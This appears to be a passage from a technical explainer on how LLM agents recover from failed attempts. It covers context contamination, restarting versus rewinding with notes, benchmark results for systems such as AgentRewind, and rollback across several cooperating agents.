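In the loop above, a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one. This is true of an agent that rewinds to the start of the step, but not of one that continues with the failed attempt in its context. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models the agent that continues.

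An attempt consists of T tool calls, and it succeeds only if every call does. In the first attempt, each call fails with probability ε₀, so the attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T. After a failure, the error rate per call rises to ε₁, and each later attempt succeeds with the lower probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. Contamination is all or nothing in this model, so a second failure does not raise the error rate further.

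For K attempts all to fail, the first must fail, with probability 1 − p₀, and so must each of the K − 1 later ones, with probability 1 − p₁ each. The chance of success within K attempts is therefore:

P(success within K) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

Yang applies this to results from Verdent, which makes a coding agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the agent resolved 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would resolve 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%. Yang's formula gives the observed 81.2% when p₁ is 0.113, because 0.239 × 0.887² is 0.188.

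On this reading, a failed attempt cuts the next attempt's chance of success from 76% to 11%. Yang also assumes eight tool calls per attempt and calculates that contamination raises each call's failure rate about sevenfold, from 3.4% to 23.9%. That factor depends on the assumed number of calls, and the same data would give a factor of 3.7 with one call per attempt.

### Why the close fit proves nothing

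Yang reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001, but a close fit was certain in advance because the formula has two adjustable numbers and the data consist of only two numbers. Yang set p₀ equal to the success rate for one attempt and then solved for the p₁ that reproduces the success rate for three attempts.

A model without contamination fits equally well. Suppose the agent can solve 81.2% of the tasks, each with a 93.7% chance per attempt, and can never solve the rest. It then succeeds on 0.812 × 0.937, or 76.1%, of tasks at the first attempt, and after three attempts it has solved nearly all of the 81.2% it can solve. The success rate also drops sharply after a failure in this model, but only because most of the remaining tasks are ones the agent can never solve, not because it performs worse on the second attempt.

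When nothing carries over between attempts, the benefit of retrying varies greatly by task. Liu and colleagues gave models 32 separate attempts at each of several addition and multiplication problems, some in decimal and some in base 7. A small DeepSeek reasoning model solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on the first attempt and 98% within 32. It solved no base-7 multiplications with seven or more digits in 32 attempts. It might have solved some with more attempts, but further retries seemed unlikely to be worthwhile.

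Some of the software tasks may also be unsolvable for reasons unrelated to the agent. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, and it runs its own evaluations on only the 484 tasks it could validate on its infrastructure. This makes it more likely that there are tasks no agent passes, but it does not show that they amount to 18.8%.

Success rates after other numbers of attempts would help distinguish the two explanations. After two attempts, Yang's model predicts a success rate of 78.8% and the model with impossible tasks predicts 80.9%. After ten, they predict 91.9% and 81.2%, a difference that would be easy to detect. Verdent reported success rates only for one and three attempts.

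Yang's own comparison data weaken the case further. Two other coding agents, USEagent and OpenHands, made five attempts each, starting fresh every time with no failed attempt in the context. By Yang's figures, USEagent rose from 33.2% to 49.5%, while independent attempts would have reached 86.7%. OpenHands rose from 26.8% to 44.1%, while independent attempts would have reached 79.0%. These gaps of 37 and 35 percentage points are about twice Verdent's 17, although Verdent made three attempts instead of five. Yang attributes them to some tasks being harder than others, which is surely right and would also explain Verdent's gap.

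A more basic problem is that Verdent's agent may not have kept its context between attempts. Yang labels the attempts "same context", but Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes them only as "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" and compares them to developers' "iterative trials and rollbacks". A later company page, Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5*, explains the three-attempt score with the words "you roll back and try again". These descriptions do not establish whether the agent kept its context, since a developer can roll back the code and stay in the same conversation. If the agent started afresh each time, the data contain no contamination to measure.

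### What survives of Yang's theorems

Yang also proves that clearing the context before each retry raises the chance of success whenever p₁ is below p₀ and there are at least two attempts. With clean restarts, that chance is 1 − (1 − p₀)^K. The written proof reverses the condition on p₁ and p₀, but the inequality between the two chances of success is correct.

However, the model assumes that p₁ is below p₀. A failed attempt can contain useful information, such as an error message that identifies the bug or a record of an approach that didn't work. If this information helps more than the errors in the context hurt, p₁ is higher than p₀ and clearing the context makes a retry less likely to succeed. Yang's advice that clearing is "always beneficial", and the estimate that it would have let Verdent's agent resolve 21% more tasks, both depend on the fitted value of p₁.

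A further theorem, on the best number of tool calls per attempt when the total number of calls is fixed, does not follow from Yang's success formula and is not a sound basis for planning a system. The proof uses the wrong expression for the chance of failure, with the first attempt's chance of success in place of its chance of failure. It also gets the sign of a second derivative wrong, so the point it identifies as best is the worst point of that incorrect expression.

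The success formula itself favours the shortest possible attempts, because each is more likely to succeed and the budget covers more of them. With 80 calls and the error rates fitted to Verdent's agent, the theorem recommends about 25 calls per attempt, enough for three attempts. The success formula gives that plan a 43% chance, compared with 92% for ten attempts of eight calls each. (In practice, of course, a task needs a certain number of calls, and a developer can't simply choose a smaller one.)

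### Errors in the context that cause more errors

Success rates over repeated attempts cannot show whether an agent fails because of errors in its context or because the task is difficult. To distinguish these causes, an experiment has to give a model the same task with and without those errors.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's earlier errors affect its later accuracy, using a deliberately simple task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlling what fraction of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model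 updated the previous total correctly, so an old mistake in the total did not automatically count as a new one.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Some of the decline over a long task had a different cause, since accuracy fell below its starting level even when every earlier answer was right. This second kind of decline mostly disappeared in larger models. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they too got worse as errors in the history increased.

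Sinha and colleagues suggest that mistakes in a model's context lead to more mistakes because of how models learn. A model trains largely by predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. The same tendency helps when the context contains good examples, so it isn't simply a defect that developers could remove.

Keeping fewer past turns in the context improved the accuracy of Gemma3 12B, one of Google's smaller models. This worked because the task needs only the latest total, whereas most agents' work needs more than the latest result. Prompting models to re-check earlier totals was less successful. It helped the Gemma models in early turns, but the extra text soon filled their context.

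The effect probably depends on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) later tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes and found that they could maintain an explicit counter when each turn only added 1, but could not maintain a running sum.

Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run collapsed. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, looked like self-conditioning, as did 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on a set of household tasks. These judgments are subjective, and the study had no matching runs with the errors removed for comparison.

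### Reading a failed solution before trying again

A retry differs greatly from a running total because the model sees a complete failed attempt and has to produce a better one. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by comparing how 11 reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, performed with and without incorrect solutions in the context. The tasks covered mathematics, science, code and number puzzles, and the researchers instructed the models to verify each draft before writing a new solution.

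The drafts came from the three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) that did best on each task. Most models were therefore reading another model's failed draft, much as a downstream agent does. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems on which those three models had produced both right and wrong answers, so every problem was solvable. This avoids the ambiguity that weakens Yang's data.

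The table shows accuracy for six of the models on 60 competition mathematics problems. Each figure is an average of Cheng and colleagues' results over four sets, with equal weight given to each set.

| Model | No draft in context | One failed draft | Two failed drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
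| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

A single failed draft sharply reduced the accuracy of the open-weight models. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, lost almost two-thirds of its accuracy. The two proprietary models lost only 2 or 3 percentage points on average, though the loss varied by problem set. GPT-5 lost about 6 points on two sets and almost nothing on the other two. Both proprietary models are from 2025, so current ones may lose even less, but the researchers tested proprietary models only on these mathematics problems because of the cost.

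Wrong earlier turns can still harm stronger models on other tasks. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models on spatial reasoning problems with and without wrong earlier turns, with 50 attempts at each problem. For GPT-4.1, the success rate on a problem in a clean conversation barely predicted the success rate after two wrong turns (a rank correlation of 0.13). The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A problem that a model normally solves can therefore become one it gets wrong, although success after wrong turns was much more predictable for Gemini. The correlations compare success across problems and don't measure how much the average success rate fell.

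To study how a failed draft affects later attempts, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each solution is a tree of operations, so the researchers could measure how similar two solutions were by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. Solutions written after reading a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch were. The models tended to follow the draft's steps rather than simply copy its answer.

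GPT-OSS-20B, the most affected model, gradually lost accuracy when it repeatedly revised its own previous answer. Its accuracy rose steadily when it instead produced separate answers and took the most common one. At least for a self-contained problem, this amounts to restarting cleanly each time and voting at the end.

### Knowing that the attempt failed

A harness usually retries because it has detected that an attempt failed. Reporting the failure to the model might seem enough to solve the problem.

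Cheng and colleagues labelled the draft as incorrect and warned the model against copying its answer, but accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks. The exception was a general knowledge test, where a model can presumably recall the right answer without following a line of reasoning.

When the Nemotron models, from Nvidia, had themselves concluded that the draft was wrong, they recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal level even after correctly rejecting the draft. Selecting these cases afterwards favours the models, since they may spot errors more often in problems they find easier, which makes GPT-OSS-20B's result more striking. The result also fits the 95 failed runs described earlier, in which agents often acknowledged contrary evidence but no response removed all of the wrong state.

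Changing what the model reads worked better than warning it. In one method, the model first wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, then used it to select which of the draft's steps to keep. On difficult science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 17% to 44%, close to the 47% it scored with no draft. Results varied by task. The method at least doubled the computation for each draft and relied on the model's own judgement about which steps were sound.

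Training helped less consistently. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. On one set of mathematics problems, its accuracy when given a failed draft rose from 18% to 41%, but on another it rose only from 19% to 21%. The trained model also became worse at using correct drafts. A system that discards earlier work more readily also loses more good work, a trade-off that Yang's model excludes by assumption.

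### When the earlier conversation is the problem

In a real conversation, the model's earlier mistakes are mixed with correct statements, new instructions and a lot of other text. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions, for tasks such as writing code or solving a maths problem, into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once.

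Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full answer too early and then stuck to it. They list over-reliance on earlier wrong answers as one of four causes, along with premature answers, long-winded replies and too little attention to the middle of the conversation.

One of their variations resembles a retry. After giving the task piece by piece, the user restated all of it in one final message, with the earlier conversation still in the model's context. On the four tasks tested, GPT-4o scored 59.1% without the restatement, 76.6% with it, and 90.9% when it received the same pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the figures were 50.4%, 66.5% and 84.4%. Restating the task recovered only about half of the loss for each model.

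The remaining gap measures the effect of the whole earlier conversation, not just its wrong answers. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) also disputes the diagnosis. It attributes the drop to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and proposes a second model that rewrites ambiguous requests as explicit instructions. This explains failures well when information is still missing, but it is less convincing for the 14 to 18 points that remain lost after the user has spelled everything out.

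*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which a harness could sometimes leave out all of the model's earlier replies without reducing the quality of the conversation. Leaving them out could cause problems when they are the only record of what an agent has already done.

### Whether reasoning models are less affected

The findings on reasoning models seem to conflict. When Sinha and colleagues switched on the thinking mode of the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. But all 11 models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment were reasoning models, and most performed much worse. The two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64% and 61% of their normal performance in gradual conversations, about the same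 as the models without reasoning.

The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ in what a model can use besides its earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. The words and the dictionary were still in the context, so the models could work from those instead. The harness had also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, leaving only the totals. A failed mathematics solution contains much more that could mislead the model, because it lays out plausible steps to the wrong answer. In a gradual conversation, the model has not yet received some of the information it needs. The experiments did not vary these conditions separately, so this explanation is a guess.

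If this explanation is right, reasoning would not have helped the buyer much. A reasoning model can recompute a total from its parts, but the buyer had only the planner's approval and a wrong price in the shared record. To find the error, it would have had to open the seller's page again.

Reasoning seems to improve recovery on some tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-following models on tasks that benefit from step-by-step work. The absolute rate was still low, at 23% on a set of visual puzzles. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often.

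A long context may also make a model check its reasoning less carefully. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra text in the context led models to reason more briefly and check themselves less often. The researchers then added a prompt to the end of this reasoning, telling the model to check everything again. This improved accuracy, but more so when they removed the extra text first. A model that continues after several failures will usually have a longer context than one that restarts, so it may check its work less carefully even if nothing in that context is false.

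An error can also cause later errors within a single stretch of reasoning. *FoE* (2026) traces later errors in a model's reasoning back to the earlier values or assumptions they reuse. Correcting only a later error usually failed to prevent new ones, while correcting its source was much more effective.

### When both mechanisms operate

Rejected candidates can also make accepted errors more common by contaminating retries. The 67% ceiling for the 20-step run applies if rejected candidates have no effect on later attempts. Suppose instead that they stay in the agent's context and raise the share of wrong results among accepted candidates from 2% on the first attempt to 6% on later ones (the 6% is invented for illustration). The check rejects the first candidate at 30% of steps, so with unlimited attempts the overall share of wrong results is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6%, or 3.2%. This lowers the ceiling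 to 0.968^20, or 52%.

Clearing the rejected candidates before each retry would bring the ceiling back to 67%. Raising it further would require the check to reject more of the errors it now accepts, or the agent to make fewer of those errors.

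## Restarting, resuming and rewinding

Clearing a failed attempt removes an error only if the new attempt starts from a point before the error. Suppose the purchasing system saves three checkpoints: A before the research agent starts, B after it records the price, and C after the planner approves the order. The payment service then refuses the charge.

Resuming loads C, the latest checkpoint, so the buyer finds the same approval and places the same order. Rewinding to B removes the approval, but the planner rereads "$5 per box of ten", calculates $100 and approves the purchase again. Only A comes before the mistake, so if the harness rewinds to A or restarts the whole system, the research agent looks up the price again and may read it correctly this time.

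B and C work correctly as checkpoints, since the harness saved them completely and can restore them exactly, including the wrong price. Whether a reset helps therefore depends on what the harness saves, restores and carries into the new attempt, and on who chooses the return point and how.

### What happens during a reset

*AgentRewind* describes a system that rewinds context and files together. The system saves a matching copy of both before each decision the model makes. The harness keeps the contexts in a log and the files in a Git repository (a store of file versions) outside the agent's workspace.

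The working agent decides when to rewind and how far. One tool lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each. To rewind, the agent calls a second tool with its chosen checkpoint and a required note about the failed attempt. The harness then stops the running process and starts a new one from that checkpoint, with the notes from all rewinds so far.

AgentRewind still leaves small gaps. If the workspace is a Git repository, rewinding restores the files but not the repository's history, so commits from the abandoned attempt remain.

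Restarting doesn't require choosing a return point. In the version that AgentRewind uses for comparison, the harness restarts after every rejected submission and carries over only a file of notes, which it compiles from test results. The notes record which requirement failed, the feedback on it, and any requirements that used to pass but no longer do.

*Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called GA-Rollback. A second model, the assistant, reviews the agent's actions while the agent works and identifies the earliest one that looks wrong. The harness then resets the environment to its starting state and replays every action before that one, rather than restoring a saved copy. The agent tries again with the assistant's explanation in its context. Replaying works well in a simulated shop or household,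 where the same actions lead to the same state. It could go wrong in the purchasing system, because the seller's page might have changed in the meantime.

### Choosing the return point

In AgentRewind, the agent that made a mistake also has to find where it began. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes Rollback-Induced Reflection, a system that divides this job. The working agent can request a rewind and give a reason, but a reviewer decides whether to grant it. The reviewer also inspects the run on a schedule, in case the agent hasn't noticed that it is stuck. If the reviewer approves a rewind, a selector narrows the history to a stretch that probably contains the cause, then picks one checkpoint from it. The agent, reviewer and selector all use the same language model with different instructions.

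The selector's rule is to choose the latest checkpoint that does not contain the cause of the failure. A later checkpoint would bring the cause back, and an earlier one would discard sound work. In the purchasing system, this rule gives A only if the selector identifies the wrong price as the cause. If it attributes the failure to the planner's decision, it will choose B, and if it attributes the failure to a fault in the payment service, it will choose C.

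| Method | What the harness saves | Who chooses the return point | What the harness restores | What it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resume | Latest state | Nobody, since it is always the latest checkpoint | Whatever the checkpoint contains | Everything in the checkpoint |
| Restart with notes | Original files | Nobody, since it is always the start | Original files, with an empty context | Test results from all failed attempts |
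| AgentRewind | Context and files before each model decision | The working agent | Context and files | The agent's notes from all rewinds |
| GA-Rollback | List of actions | A second model | Environment, by replaying actions, and matching context | The second model's explanation and past mistakes |
| Rollback-Induced Reflection | Context and environment before each action | A selector, after a reviewer approves | Context and environment | Facts learned, past progress and the reason for the last failure |

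A rewind can work even when the diagnosis is wrong. In one run on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, an agent tried to pick up a battery that was in another room. The simulator reported only that the action was unrecognised, so the agent blamed the wording of the command, and the stored notes contained the same explanation. The agent then moved a painting, and the reviewer approved a rewind because the painting might have been the wrong object. The rewind happened to return the agent to the room with the battery, where the same command worked.

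Even a correct diagnosis doesn't always remove the error, because GA-Rollback limits how many steps it can go back at once. If the assistant traces an error further back than that, the harness stops at the limit, which can be after the error.

The evidence for GA-Rollback is mixed. Li and colleagues used it to raise Qwen2.5-14B's average success rate on number puzzles, household tasks and online shopping from 39.2% to 48.8%, but on the shopping tasks it used about six times as many tokens and took about five times as long. They found long tasks difficult, partly because the assistant struggled to identify which step to return to. Yu, Yao and colleagues later tested it on longer tasks with DeepSeek-V3, where it averaged 47.7%, against 62.9% for a standard agent with no recovery method. On the science tasks, they found that it rewound about three times per task, compared with about once for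 their own system. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but the result suggests frequent rewinds can do more harm than good.

The system averaged 69.4% with DeepSeek-V3. Across the three models tested, it scored 4.6 to 7.8 percentage points higher than the agent with no recovery method.

### How much rewinding helped

AgentRewind introduces MettleBench, a benchmark built from five existing sets of engineering tasks. Each of its 82 tasks has between 5 and 12 requirements, and an agent succeeds only if it meets all of them. After each submission, a test program reports the first unmet requirement to the agent. A run fails after five consecutive submissions fail on the same requirement.

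*AgentRewind* reports the success rates in the table, which are averages over three runs. "Safety review" means continuing while another model blocks any action it considers unsafe.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Restart with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind did best with both models, although its lead over restarting with GPT-5.4 mini was not statistically significant. Its advantage was small on tasks that needed relatively few steps and much larger on longer ones. It also beat continuing by 16 to 26 percentage points in each of three harnesses.

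These results may overstate the benefit for ordinary work. The same team designed the system and the benchmark, and many MettleBench tasks involve operations that the agent's own tools can't undo, such as overwriting a source file. The agent also receives feedback from the test program each time its work falls short, and in AgentRewind runs that feedback includes a reminder to consider going back.

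A second experiment compared continuing and rewinding from identical starting points. The researchers took 50 runs in which a continuing agent had failed for good and made two copies of each final state. They prompted an agent in each copy to try a different approach, but only one of the two could rewind. The agents that could rewind recovered in 30% of cases (15 of 50), compared with 8% (4 of 50) for those that could only continue.

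### When a restart throws away too much

On MettleBench, restarting with notes did much better than continuing, but it did worse on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. There, agents completed 63 tasks (70.8%) by restarting, 70 (78.7%) by continuing and 74 (83.1%) with AgentRewind, only four more than by continuing.

The likely reason is that this kind of restart follows every rejected submission, however small the fault. If an agent has done nine-tenths of a task correctly, fixing the last tenth is usually easier than doing everything again. Restarting is more useful when an agent has damaged something it can't repair, which probably happens more often in MettleBench.

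The researchers illustrated both problems with a MettleBench task in which the agent had to repair Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and then build a catalogue of image files stored in FITS, a standard astronomical format. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged so that the repaired library would still reject them. All the runs used GPT-5.4 mini.

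The agent that continued repaired the library but ran the catalogue generator in the wrong mode, which replaced the six malformed files with valid images. The agent later created new malformed files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents differed from the originals'. The run ended with 9 of 10 requirements met.

Each restart restored the original six files but discarded the library repairs. Over 26 restarts, some attempts damaged the files again, and others left out a changelog entry or part of another record. The last attempt met 8 of 10 requirements.

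The AgentRewind agent made the same mistake with the generator. It then rewound to just before that run, restoring the six files and keeping the repairs. Its note described the damage the wrong mode had caused. On the next attempt, the agent used the right mode and met all 10 requirements.

### Resetting only part of the state

*AgentRewind* tested which parts of a rewind matter by removing one part of the system at a time and rerunning the 82 tasks with GPT-5.4. The table gives the success rates, along with the rate for continuing without a rewind.

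| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| Continue, with no rewinding | 62.2% |
| No note on the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

Two of the three partial resets did worse than never rewinding. Restoring the context but not the files gives the agent a false picture of its own work. In the astronomy task, the conversation would return to a point before the agent ran the generator, but the files would still contain the damage. An agent that never rewinds at least has an accurate record of what it did. The note could mention the damage, but evidently that didn't make up for the mismatch.

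An agent rewound without a note returns to the same context and files, so it is likely to make the same decision again. The experiment probably exaggerates this problem, because the researchers set the model to choose its most likely output each time. With more random output, an agent would be more likely to try something different by chance. When Yu, Yao and colleagues removed the notes from their own system, it scored 69.4% on ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, slightly above the 67.9% of an agent with no recovery method, so rewinding without notes is not always harmful. The full system, with notes, scored 76.8%.

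Restoring the files but leaving the failed attempt in the context was only slightly better than continuing. The purchasing system could have a similar problem. If the harness deleted the wrong price from the shared record but not from the planner's context, the planner would still see "$5 per box of ten" in its context. If the harness cleared the planner's context but kept the record, the planner would read the wrong price there again. Rolling back also becomes harder once several agents have used the same result, since each may hold a copy.

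### When repeating work pays

Going further back is more likely to remove an error, but it repeats more work. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off. They ran Qwen3 30B on 30 tasks it normally completed reliably, such as managing files and booking travel. They interrupted each run once with a temporary fault: a malformed model reply, a rate limit, a tool error or a timeout. Early faults affected the second call to the model or to a tool, and late ones came about 70% of the way through the run.

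The researchers then compared resuming with an error notice added, restarting, and rewinding the conversation and tools to the start of the interrupted turn (the work on the latest user message). They compared energy use by dividing the total for all runs, including failed ones, by the number of runs that finished correctly.

The table combines Panigrahy and colleagues' results for the four types of fault, with energy rounded to the nearest 10 joules.

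| Fault and recovery | Correct runs | Energy per run | Energy per correct run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, restart | 112 of 120 | 1,230 J | 1,320 J |
| Early, rewind one turn | 98 of 120 | 1,100 J | 1,350 J |
| Early, resume | 91 of 120 | 1,290 J | 1,700 J |
| Late, restart | 112 of 120 | 1,720 J | 1,840 J |
| Late, rewind one turn | 106 of 120 | 1,310 J | 1,480 J |
| Late, resume | 104 of 120 | 1,210 J | 1,390 J |

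After early faults, restarting used 22% less energy per correct run than resuming, but after late faults, resuming used 24% less than restarting. Restarting still produced more correct runs after late faults, so a user who cares mainly about correctness might prefer it. Rewinding one turn was a good compromise because, of the recoveries tested, it used the least extra energy on average compared with the best choice for each type of fault.

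Their analysis leads to a fairly simple rule. Let E be the energy for one complete run and W the energy needed to repeat the work that a reset discards. Let X be any extra energy that an agent uses when it keeps its work and has to recover from the fault. A run with a reset then costs E + W in total, and a run without one costs E + X. Dividing each by its chance of success gives the cost per correct result, so the reset is cheaper when:

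(E + W) / p(reset) < (E + X) / p(keep)

If X is small enough to ignore, this simplifies to:

W / E < p(reset) / p(keep) − 1

Repeating work is worthwhile when the share of the task to be repeated is smaller than the relative gain in the chance of success. If a reset raises that chance from 60% to 90%, the relative gain is one half, so restarting is worthwhile during the first half of the task.

In the experiment, restarting after an early fault raised the success rate by 23% in relative terms and repeated about a fifth of a run. Those two effects alone would have reduced the energy used per success only slightly. The larger saving came from avoiding the extra energy that resumed runs used, which was enough to make their total higher than that of restarted runs. After a late fault, restarting raised the success rate by only 8% in relative terms and repeated about 70% of a run.

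Under this rule, going back to A is worthwhile in the purchasing system however much work it repeats, because resuming from C can never succeed. Going back to B repeats less work but also never succeeds, so that work is wasted. The same reasoning supports choosing the latest checkpoint without the error, because going back any further repeats more work without improving the chance of success.

The main experiment used temporary faults, which do not leave wrong information behind, so it did not test corrupted state. In a smaller test that came closer, the researchers changed an argument in one of the agent's tool calls, and the tool accepted it without reporting an error. After early mistakes of this kind, resuming produced 3 correct runs out of 13 and restarting produced 12 out of 13. At those rates, restarting would be worthwhile at any stage of a task. The figures are only a rough guide,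 because the researchers left out runs in which the agent corrected itself, so the two groups don't contain exactly the same tasks. In practice, a harness would also need to detect the mistake without an error report from the tool.

### Clear everything or keep a note

Researchers disagree about how much of a failed attempt the next one should see. Evidence from the previous section supports clearing everything. By Yang's inequality, a clean restart is better whenever a failed attempt lowers the chance of success, and most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested did worse after reading a failed solution, even with a warning. A note left for the next attempt may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the failure, because the agent that wrote it has just failed.

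Others would discard the attempt but keep a short account of it. Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known early example. After a failed attempt, the agent writes down what went wrong and reads the note before trying again. AgentRewind and Rollback-Induced Reflection use notes for the same purpose but also restore the environment. Li and colleagues found that adding Reflexion to GA-Rollback raised average success with Qwen2.5-14B from 48.8% to 53.8%.

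Notes alone are less dependable. An agent can learn from a note that it damaged a file, but the note doesn't repair the file. When Yu, Yao and colleagues tested Reflexion without rewinding, it improved the average success rate with two models but lowered it from 62.9% to 58.1% with DeepSeek-V3.

The two sides seem to have different failures in mind. After a temporary fault, there is usually nothing to learn, so a note is of little use. In Panigrahy and colleagues' study, restarting without notes succeeded in 93% of runs, the same rate as in runs with no fault. But if the agent made a bad decision that it would probably repeat, a clean restart gives it no reason to choose differently. In the astronomy task, the note about the generator's mode provided the information the next attempt needed.

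In the purchasing system, the right choice depends on why the research agent misread the price. If the error was random, a clean restart will probably fix it. If the seller's page is confusing, the agent may well misread it again unless its instructions include a warning to read more carefully. The harness usually can't distinguish these cases, so keeping a short note seems the better default, as long as the note is accurate.

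### When the note carries the error

Notes are meant to survive the reset, so false notes survive as well. Yu, Yao and colleagues describe a run in ALFWorld, a simulated household, in which an agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It first picked up a hand towel. The agent can hold only one object, so it could not then pick up a cloth, but the simulator returned only "Nothing happens" for each attempt. The reviewer wrongly concluded that the cloth was not something the agent could pick up, and the system stored this conclusion in its notes.

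The harness rewound nine times. The early rewinds could not help because they returned to a point where the agent was already holding the towel. The fourth went back to the beginning, when the agent's hand was empty and the task was possible again. But the notes still discouraged it from taking the cloth, and it immediately picked up the towel again. It ran out of steps without completing the task.

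The design of the notes made this worse. After each rewind, the system replaces its explanation of the latest failure, but it only adds to its list of general facts about the environment. It recorded the claim about the cloth as a general fact, so later attempts added similar entries and never removed the first. Four of the five entries the researchers reproduce contain the claim that the agent can't pick up the cloth.

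The system's instructions for explaining failures already cover this kind of mistake. The model is supposed to treat only completed actions and their results as evidence, state the conditions under which something failed, and avoid claiming that something is impossible in general. The instructions include the warning that "a bare 'X does not work' bans X everywhere". A better note in the household run would have been that the agent could not pick up the cloth while holding the towel, but the model had no direct evidence for this because the simulator gave the same reply to several kinds of failed action. Instructions for writing notes can limit how far a wrong explanation spreads, but they can't give the model the correct explanation.

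The purchasing system could make a similar mistake. Suppose the buyer writes, "The price is $5 per box, but the payment service keeps rejecting the order." Even if the harness then rewinds to A and deletes the shared record, the research agent will find the wrong price in the note and may not check the seller's page. A note that reported only what happened would be more useful: "We expected to pay $100 for 20 boxes, but the seller charged $1,000." The research agent could work out from this that a box of ten costs $50 and that $5 is the price of a single item.

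## Finding and repairing work that other agents have already used

Rewinding the whole purchasing system to checkpoint A removes the wrong price from every agent, but it also discards everything else the agents have done since. Rewinding only the research agent would keep more of that work, but it would leave the planner's $100 estimate and the buyer's approval unchanged, both of which depend on the wrong price.

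When a single agent rewinds its context and files to a point before a mistake, it removes the mistake and everything it concluded afterward. With several agents, the harness also has to identify which of the others used the discarded result and what they produced from it.

### Orphaned results and the domino effect

Researchers studied this problem in distributed systems long before language models. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002), describe separate programs, called processes, that exchange messages and save checkpoints. A process that fails may return to a checkpoint from before it sent a message. If it can't be relied on to produce the same message again, the receiver becomes an orphan, because its state depends on a message that the sender's state no longer contains. The orphan has to go back to a point before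 the message arrived, which can orphan other processes. Similarly, the planner's $100 estimate is orphaned once the harness discards the price it came from.

A set of checkpoints, one per process, is consistent if every message recorded as received in one checkpoint is recorded as sent in the sender's checkpoint. The set can still be consistent if a message has been sent but has not yet arrived. The most recent consistent set is called the recovery line.

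The recovery line can be far back. Suppose the planner asks the research agent for a delivery time and a price. The research agent looks up the delivery time, saves a checkpoint, then looks up the price and replies. The planner has one checkpoint from the start and another from after it read the reply.

When the price turns out to be wrong, the research agent returns to its checkpoint. The planner's later checkpoint contains the price, so the planner has to return to the start. The planner had not yet asked for anything at that point, so the research agent's checkpoint now contains a request that nobody sent. The research agent has to return to the start too, and the correct delivery time is lost. This chain of rollbacks is called the domino effect.

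Processes can avoid it by coordinating their checkpoints, so that the latest set is always consistent. Checkpoints A, B and C are coordinated if each holds the state of all three agents. Coordination takes time, though, and a rollback then affects every agent, including those whose work was sound.

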